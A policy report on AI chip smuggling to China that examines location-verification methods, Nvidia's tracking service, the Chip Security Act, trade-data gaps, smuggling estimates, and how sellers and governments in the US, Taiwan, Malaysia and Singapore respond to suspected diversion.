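The researchers judge that a location system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, put the set-up cost at under $1 million. Both estimates could be right if most of the money goes on running the system. A few dozen trusted servers are cheap, but somebody also has to record where every chip should be and follow up on those that do not respond.

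In the researchers' simulations, delay timing cost less than inspections. It also scales better, because a trusted server can test many more chips for little extra money, while an inspector has to visit more sites. However, no regulator has yet run such a system.

The researchers expect the system to give BIS leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and to make smugglers spend money on defeating it. Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The report also warns that the methods have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

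The report recommends that, if the government goes ahead, BIS at first let each company choose any method that meets the four criteria, which for now leaves two options. After a testing period, BIS would decide whether to prescribe one.

The report also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and for reporting any chip that is elsewhere. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The Supermicro case supports the idea, because if each buyer were responsible for its own chips, Company-1 would have been reporting on itself. For the trusted servers, the researchers want an operator certified by BIS with no stake in the sales, which would exclude Nvidia.

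### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence service in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) notes that the service could also indicate which country chips were in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses data from the server and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations.

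The service was optional for its first year. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the purpose is to verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date.

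Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia will send inspectors for on-site checks. The article's headline describes the tracking as "hardware-level", which could mislead a checker, because Fleet Intelligence is software that the owner can choose not to install.

A year after its launch, Nvidia's service covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 12,500 eight-chip servers. That is at most about twice as many as Company-1, a customer in one criminal case, bought. On the price assumptions used earlier, Company-1 bought between 6,250 and 8,300 servers.

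The new requirement also leaves gaps. As announced, it applies to cloud companies outside the United States, so it would not cover Hao Global, the Texas company in Operation Gatekeeper. It also would not cover a server trader like Flying Tiger in the Taiwan case unless Nvidia treated the trader as a cloud provider. The service runs attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, so a location reading for an H200 server has no signature from the service to tie it to a particular chip.

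There is little public evidence of how well the software works. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) mentions a demonstration of the delay method on Nvidia H100s. But Nvidia does not seem to have published how often Fleet Intelligence puts a chip in the wrong country or how many false alarms it raises. BIS would need those figures to estimate how many leads it would have to investigate.

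### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Prosecutors had unsealed the Supermicro indictment a week earlier, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

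Under the main duty in the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Secretary would have a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on any controlled chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

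The bill may not lead to tracking, despite its reputation as a tracking law. Commerce decides which of about four options to require, and delay timing is only one of them. Another is periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could comply by requiring the kind of visit that allegedly failed at Company-1. The duty also applies only to chips that move after the requirement starts, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad until somebody moved or resold them.

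The bill is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip measures on 3 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the full text on 8 December and that the House could vote the same week. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the defence bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, so the requirements may change. Sellers should check the list of mechanisms and the deadlines in the version Congress passes.

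BIS does not appear to have proposed a location rule of its own or asked for public comments on one. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification, but BIS's November 2026 rule deals mainly with remote use and which countries need a licence.

### The case for a legal requirement

A voluntary tool misses smugglers, who have no reason to install it. If the law makes regular replies a condition of export, the seller and BIS can treat missing replies as a breach without first proving where the chips went. Feldgoise told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that tracking could be an effective deterrent.

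The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a commercial argument for location checks. It says BIS must currently either restrict exports broadly and push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more diversion, and that location checks would let it approve more sales safely. This seems right for countries far from China, where a fast reply is good evidence that the chips are not in China. The argument is weaker for a buyer who plans to rent the chips to a Chinese customer over the internet, because the chips would stay in the approved location and pass the check.

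The two sides now disagree less about whether diversion happens. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with what he told senators on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

### Objections to tracking, and the replies

Some critics think a tracking mechanism would make chips less secure. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) is subtitled "Building an Attack Surface", meaning that the mechanism would give hackers one more thing to attack. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches. Critics also compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in keys that would have let the US government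 read private messages.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location verification gives nobody a key to customers' data. That answers the Clipper comparison well, since the trusted server needs only a signature and a time. It does less to answer the worry about kill switches, because IAPS itself suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Congress could address that worry by forbidding remote disabling in the law.

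The strength of the privacy objection depends on the method. A delay reading gives a rough location, which the buyer has already declared, and shows that the chip is switched on. Monitoring software can collect much more, including how busy the machines are, which a cloud company may not want its supplier to know. Companies that rent the chips are also affected, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises them on what to settle with their providers. Separating the location test from the performance data would remove most of the problem.

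CSIS also raises the risk that foreign customers will trust American chips less and buy from someone else. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that required tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. China's response gives this view some support. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. A year later, Beijing condemned the three measures now in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

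Lost sales in China matter less now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there. Buyers in other countries could still turn to Chinese chips, but Nvidia has decided to monitor many of those buyers anyway, so it presumably expects to keep most of them. A law would also bind its American competitors, so a customer could not avoid monitoring by switching to AMD.

The chip industry's association has called tracking mandates potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November makes the association's objection hard to sustain,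 at least for newer chips that are running and connected.

Hoefer would prefer better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud services and diplomacy. These are all worth doing, but prosecutors allege that insiders helped defeat the vetting in the Taiwan and Supermicro cases. A chip's signed reply does not depend on a sales manager's honesty. R Street has a fair complaint that the defence bill is a poor place to debate such a law, even though the committee voted unanimously.

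### What silence would have shown

Suppose Supermicro had required every server it sold to Company-1 to check in from the data centres named in the allegedly false leases. If prosecutors are right, at least 50,000 chips would have failed to check in. The dummy servers could not have replied in their place, because a replica has no chip to sign a reply.

The silence would have shown that the servers were not running at the declared sites with the required software, though not that they were in China. That contradicted the leases and was a good reason to withhold the next delivery.

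A deadline for the first reply would have limited the loss. From mid-2024 Company-1's spending averaged about $130 million a month, enough for about 430 servers at $300,000 each. If Supermicro had allowed 60 days for installation, it would have delivered roughly 870 servers before the first deadline passed, about a tenth of the eventual total. Orders did not arrive that evenly. About 1,700 servers allegedly went to China within three weeks in spring 2025, too quickly for a 60-day deadline to stop them, but by then the earlier servers would have gone months without replying. The rule would also have worked only if the managers who allegedly got shipment holds lifted could not override it.

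The method would have worked less well in some of the other cases.

| Case | What a remote check might have shown | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan B300 servers (alleged) | No replies from the first 66 servers before release of the last 64 | Fujian is so close that only a very fast reply rules out China |
| Hao Global's first order in Gatekeeper (admitted) | No replies from boards sold for use in the United States | The committee's bill covers exports, and Hsu declared a domestic sale |
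| Servers for Megaspeed ordered through a company in Japan (alleged) | No replies from Japan | A list of Megaspeed's own purchases would have left them out |
| Gigabyte system found in Shanghai (reported) | No replies, or replies too slow for Malaysia | Somebody had to record the Malaysian site at the time of sale |

The Megaspeed case is a good argument for CSET's central record, because a record organised by chip would also have included the servers that other companies had ordered.

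### Boxed and offline chips

Large stocks of chips can stay in storage for reasons that are innocent or at least not hidden. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is enough for 75,000 eight-chip servers, and none of the chips would have responded to a remote check.

The owner should therefore have to declare whether each server is running, in storage, under repair or sold. An inspector should check any large stored stock in person. Otherwise a buyer could explain every missing reply by saying that the server was still in its box.

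Some owners, such as defence ministries and banks, keep servers off the internet for good security reasons. They could connect the machines for a short test on an agreed date, or accept physical inspections instead. The seller should agree on one of these options with the owner before delivery, because an owner who first mentions an offline data centre after the servers have stopped responding to location checks is harder to believe.

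Even honest owners will have some chips that fail to reply. If a million chips were in the system and 2% were silent on a given day because of maintenance or network faults, BIS would have 20,000 silent chips, far more than it could inspect, so it would have to look for patterns. An owner with 4,000 chips would normally have about 80 silent at once, so all 4,000 being silent for a month would stand out. BIS should keep a separate list of chips that have never replied, because a chip that replied for months and then stopped may be broken, but a whole order that has never replied may never have reached the data centre.

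## Finding diversion from outside records and acting on a failed check

When servers don't respond to a location check, someone still has to find out where they went. A buyer who has sent them abroad may control what an inspector sees at the site, but doesn't control the records kept by foreign customs services, lenders or repair shops. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

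Such a discrepancy seldom proves who diverted what. It can still justify holding the next delivery while the seller investigates.

### Records the buyer does not control

An outside record is most useful when the person who made it needed it to be accurate and had no reason to protect the buyer. Loan records are a good example, because a lender may have to seize the equipment. According to a Reuters report cited by TechSpot, companies linked to Alice Huang, the businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed, used AI equipment to secure financing. Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of this equipment, much of it at the same Shanghai data centre as the Gigabyte system that reporters traced to a sale in Malaysia.

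Borrowers in China can be fairly open about such equipment because selling these chips is not illegal there, though a filing can still be wrong. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes financing documents that show the Chinese AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

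Bank transfers show who paid, even if the invoice names someone else. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that $176 million moved by wire in the case against the Los Angeles-area owner of Earthmade Computer, who was arrested in October. A seller can ask its customer for payment records, but only investigators can make a bank produce them.

Freight and customs data can connect a shipment to a company. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Both totals are small because C4ADS counted only chips that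 the records explicitly mention, so a shipment labelled "adapters" would not appear.

Investigators can use electricity bills to test a claim that servers are running. Suppose a buyer says that 500 H200 servers, at 10 kW each, have been working at 60% of full power for a month. They should have used about 2,160 megawatt-hours. A bill for 100 megawatt-hours would cover only about 14 servers running at full power. Idle servers use less, but 500 of them would probably still need several hundred megawatt-hours. A high bill is weak evidence that the servers are running if other customers share the meter.

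The same comparison can also be made for a whole country. Grunewald estimates that the servers OBON reportedly received in the Supermicro case would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Repair requests can help reveal diversion because chips fail. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year found at the American supercomputing centre, the 50,000 or more chips that Company-1 bought should have produced at least 225 faulty ones a year. A large customer that has never reported a fault warrants a call, and a request from Shenzhen about a server sold in Bangkok warrants a stronger response. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). This policy makes diverted servers harder to keep running, but it also means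 their owners turn to independent repair shops, where Nvidia never sees the serial numbers.

Resellers sometimes advertise restricted chips openly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, at least one of which says it gets them from Malaysia. An advertisement is weak evidence because the seller may have no stock. A photograph with a readable serial number is much stronger evidence because the manufacturer can use the number to look up the original sale.

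The US government has also created its own records. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities put location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the machines. A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once somebody repacks the server, as allegedly happened to Company-1's servers.

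### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Import records give an auditor a chip count that does not come from the buyer. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company late that year, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them.

Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were there. Nvidia also told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which have said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The 50,000 chips are therefore best described as not found in one audit. Nvidia could settle much of the question by giving BIS each chip's serial number and the address where Nvidia saw it. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

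### How the known cases came to light

According to Tavenner, BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. The table gives the earliest known lead in each case, or the earliest known official step where the first lead is unclear.

| Case | Earliest known lead or official step |
|---|---|
| Taiwan B300 servers | Investigators came across the scheme while working on a drug-smuggling case |
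| Operation Gatekeeper | BIS agents stopped 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025 |
| Supermicro | By December 2024, the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China |
| Order for 750 servers in a Thai company's name | The seller questioned the emails and the chipmaker could not verify the end user |
| Singapore server fraud | Police received an anonymous tip |
| Malaysian airport seizure, October 2026 | Customs inspected the shipment, without saying why it chose that one |
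| Gigabyte system in Shanghai | Reporters found serial numbers in Chinese documents |

In Gatekeeper, agents were stopping shipments more than two months before the warehouse company's representative told them about the pallets, so they probably had an earlier lead. The messages and camera footage in the Supermicro case show how prosecutors built the case, but not what started it. The clearest example of a seller's check working is the 750-server order, which Gerut says an unnamed company's compliance controls stopped.

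Post-shipment verification is absent from the table, perhaps partly because BIS makes few visits and publishes little about them. Even so, a compliance office that wants to hear about diversion should probably spend some of its budget on a confidential phone line. Warehouse workers, drivers and junior sales staff saw a lot in these cases, and several talked when asked.

### Comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade figures

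Every lawful shipment between two countries should appear in one country's export records and the other's import records. Researchers compare the two sets of figures to look for smuggling, because a smuggler may have to lie to only one of the customs services. A company moving AI servers out of Malaysia has reason to hide them from customs there, particularly since July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits. The importer in China has much less to fear from describing them correctly.

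*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's, a gap of $3.2 billion. If the whole gap were eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would represent about 10,700 servers, or 85,000 chips.

Differences in valuation explain only a little of the gap. Import figures normally include freight and insurance and export figures don't, but for goods this valuable that adds only a few per cent. A reseller's markup could add more. Epoch AI's smuggling study, discussed below, puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's. If every server had doubled in price between the two declarations, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would have become $1.2 billion, which still leaves $2.6 billion unexplained.

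Routing is a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose a factory in Penang sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to Shanghai. Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import from Malaysia because the servers were made there. This breaks no rules if the servers contain no controlled chips. Countries also usually exclude goods that only pass through an airport from their export figures. A researcher can test this explanation by also counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, then checking how many of those servers went on to China.

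Routing can also hide smuggling from the comparison. If China counts imports by where the goods were made, a server built in Taiwan and sent through Kuala Lumpur may appear as Taiwanese and add nothing to the gap.

Tariff heading 8471 also includes cheap notebooks, as Tom's Hardware points out, so analysts need a finer code to pick out servers. But the two countries may apply the finer codes differently, or an exporter may declare a false one. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the papers for the shipment seized in June described the goods as "computer components". Had the shipment got through, any export record would probably have listed it as parts. If this happened often, Malaysia's recorded exports of computer parts to China should exceed China's recorded imports of them.

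Epoch AI calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, which seems right. The gap is too large for valuation to explain and gives customs officers good reason to look closely at the route, but it does not identify any buyer or show that the servers held controlled chips.

Nvidia's accounts don't reliably show which countries its chips go to, because the company reports revenue by billing location, which may be in a different country (TrendForce, 2025).

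### Where "over 450,000 chips" comes from

Tavenner mentions an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

The same study also includes an estimate of 452,000 "H100-equivalents" by ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria. This is closer to 450,000 but measures computing power, so a B200 counts as more than two H100s and an A100 as less than one. Quoting these estimates without their units could cause confusion.

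| Medians, with 90% ranges | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

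The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, announced in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts with known allegations of diversion, which total about 157,000 chips. It reduces that number for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then increases it for undetected smuggling. The researchers' median assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. They based this partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

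That assumption has a very large effect. With 100,000 known diverted chips, the true total is 125,000 if investigators detect 80% of diversion and 1 million if they detect 10%.

The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each one sells. It assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. It gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first calculation. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were badly wrong.

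The allegations also carry different weight. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips make up almost a third of the 157,000, and Nvidia said after Epoch AI published that it had located nearly all of them. The model already allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China, so accepting Nvidia's statement would not lower the estimate by the full amount. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

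### What a seller should do after a failed check

A check can fail because the evidence contradicts the buyer's claims, or remain incomplete because inspectors were refused access. Sellers tend to treat an incomplete check as an administrative delay and keep shipping. It is safer to hold the next delivery in both cases and, if the check is incomplete, to give the buyer a short, fixed deadline for completing it.

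After a failed check, a seller should stop shipments of servers, spare parts and software, and stop repairs too. US rules forbid a company to sell, move, finance or service goods that it knows were exported illegally, so a routine repair can become a second violation. For the same reason, the seller should ask BIS before arranging the return of diverted servers.

Gigabyte's response shows how a seller can require too much proof before it stops shipping. The company said it would immediately halt shipments if it discovered that its Malaysian customer had broken their agreement, and that it believed it had made further, smaller shipments to the same customer after the one in question. Yet it had already matched serial numbers reported in Shanghai to a server it had sent to Malaysia. The customer may be innocent, perhaps because it resold the server to someone who lied, but Gigabyte does not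 need to know that before it pauses deliveries.

TSMC acted sooner in a related case. In October 2024, after researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip, TSMC stopped shipments to the customer that had ordered the design and informed the US government. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips through front companies.

To preserve the evidence, someone outside the sales department should copy the order file, emails, chat messages, delivery records, serial-number lists and the inspector's original photographs. The company should also switch off automatic deletion before it tells the account's sales staff about the problem. Chat messages were among the most informative records in the Supermicro and Gatekeeper cases. An inspector who could not get into a room should write down who refused, when and for what reason, because these details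 will be hard to reconstruct a year later.

**The check should extend to related buyers.** Prosecutors allege that after Supermicro's compliance team put a hold on Megaspeed, the company's co-founder had a broker order servers for Megaspeed through a company in Japan. The seller should search its other orders for the same owners, delivery address, contact people, freight company and source of payment. The source of payment is probably the hardest of these for a buyer to vary. The seller should also ask other customers who declared the same data centre to prove that they have space there.

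A company that suspects its own sale broke the rules can file a voluntary self-disclosure with BIS. It sends a short first notice, then normally has 180 days to submit the full account. When BIS sets a penalty, it treats disclosure as a mitigating factor and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating one. If only the buyer seems to be at fault, the seller can send BIS a tip. Lawyers should review either document first, but quickly enough that the servers aren't moved again in the meantime. The seller should also avoid warning the buyer about the report.

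### What the US government can do

The mildest public measure is the Unverified List, which names companies whose honesty BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. A listed company can still buy many American goods, but sellers cannot use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from it even when no licence is needed. BIS added 13 Chinese companies to the list in December 2023. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS starts the process of listing a company if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. These deadlines give foreign governments a reason to let inspectors in, and a seller could reasonably set the same deadlines for its own unfinished audits.

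The Entity List is much harsher. In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that they now need a licence for everything covered by the export rules and that BIS will presume refusal. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but does not say that any diversion occurred. BIS can therefore act on evidence that would not convict anyone. It had to name all seven companies because it has suspended its rule on affiliates, which is also why sellers have to look for related buyers.

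Licence conditions work earlier, while BIS can still withhold approval. The main recent example is the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, which includes a laboratory test and a list of remote users. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence if the holder breaks its terms, but this power doesn't cover sales that needed no licence.

BIS can impose civil penalties on companies without a criminal trial. In February 2026, it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, Gerut reports. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows for transactions of that size. The same limit applies to sellers of AI servers, so the maximum penalty on a $39 million order for 130 servers at $300,000 each would be $78 million.

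Prosecution is the slowest tool, but the only one that can send people to prison. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) describes the October case against Greg Lui, Earthmade's owner, who is accused of using false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges are unproven. Dennis counts eleven people charged in four American cases since November 2025, involving about $974 million. That total is only a rough guide to scale, because it adds the value of servers in three cases to payments received in the fourth, and some of the goods never left the country.

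### When breaking US rules is not a local crime

US export law still applies to goods after they leave the country, but a court in Taiwan or Malaysia applies its own country's law. Breaking US chip rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, which is why the defendants in the B300 case face charges of forgery and breach of trust. Those charges would have been much harder to bring if a trader there had bought the servers without lying to anyone and then sent them to China.

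This also affects extradition, because countries normally hand over a suspect only if the conduct would be a crime in both places. Taiwan also has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Malaysia created a specific offence through a permit rule that, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), covers the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Officers who stop a shipment have to show what the goods are and that nobody had a permit, but they do not have to prove that the servers were going to China. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) points out that in the October seizure, officials alleged a false declaration and a missing permit without naming the chips' maker or the final recipient.

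The rule applies only when chips leave Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. A server can therefore arrive without any Malaysian official recording who is supposed to run it, which makes it harder to notice if the server is later moved elsewhere.

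Singapore has used its fraud law against suspected diversion. Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations* reports that police arrested nine people and charged three over $390 million of Dell and Supermicro servers, which may have gone to China through Malaysia. The three are accused of lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers, so the prosecutors' case does not depend on where the servers ended up. One of the accused, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald.

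| Country | Main charge or offence | What prosecutors or customs must show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exporting without a required licence, or conspiring to | That the defendant knowingly broke the law | Suspects who stay abroad |
| Taiwan | Forgery and breach of trust | False documents, or harm to an employer | Diversion without a forged paper or a disloyal employee |
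| Malaysia | Moving US-origin AI chips out or through without a permit | What the goods are, and that there was no permit | Chips that stay in Malaysia for a Chinese user |
| Singapore | Fraud | A lie to the supplier | Diversion with the supplier's knowledge |

The laws of Taiwan and Singapore make a precise end-user statement more valuable to a seller. A signed promise to install 64 units, listed by serial number, at a named address by a certain date is either true or false, so it gives a local prosecutor much more to work with than "We will comply with all applicable laws."

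Governments also have to share what they know, and they do not seem to have done so over Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials in their 2025 investigation. Two days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. His ministry then clarified that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix rents space did not mean it had cleared the company. BIS put Speedmatrix on the Entity List ten days later.
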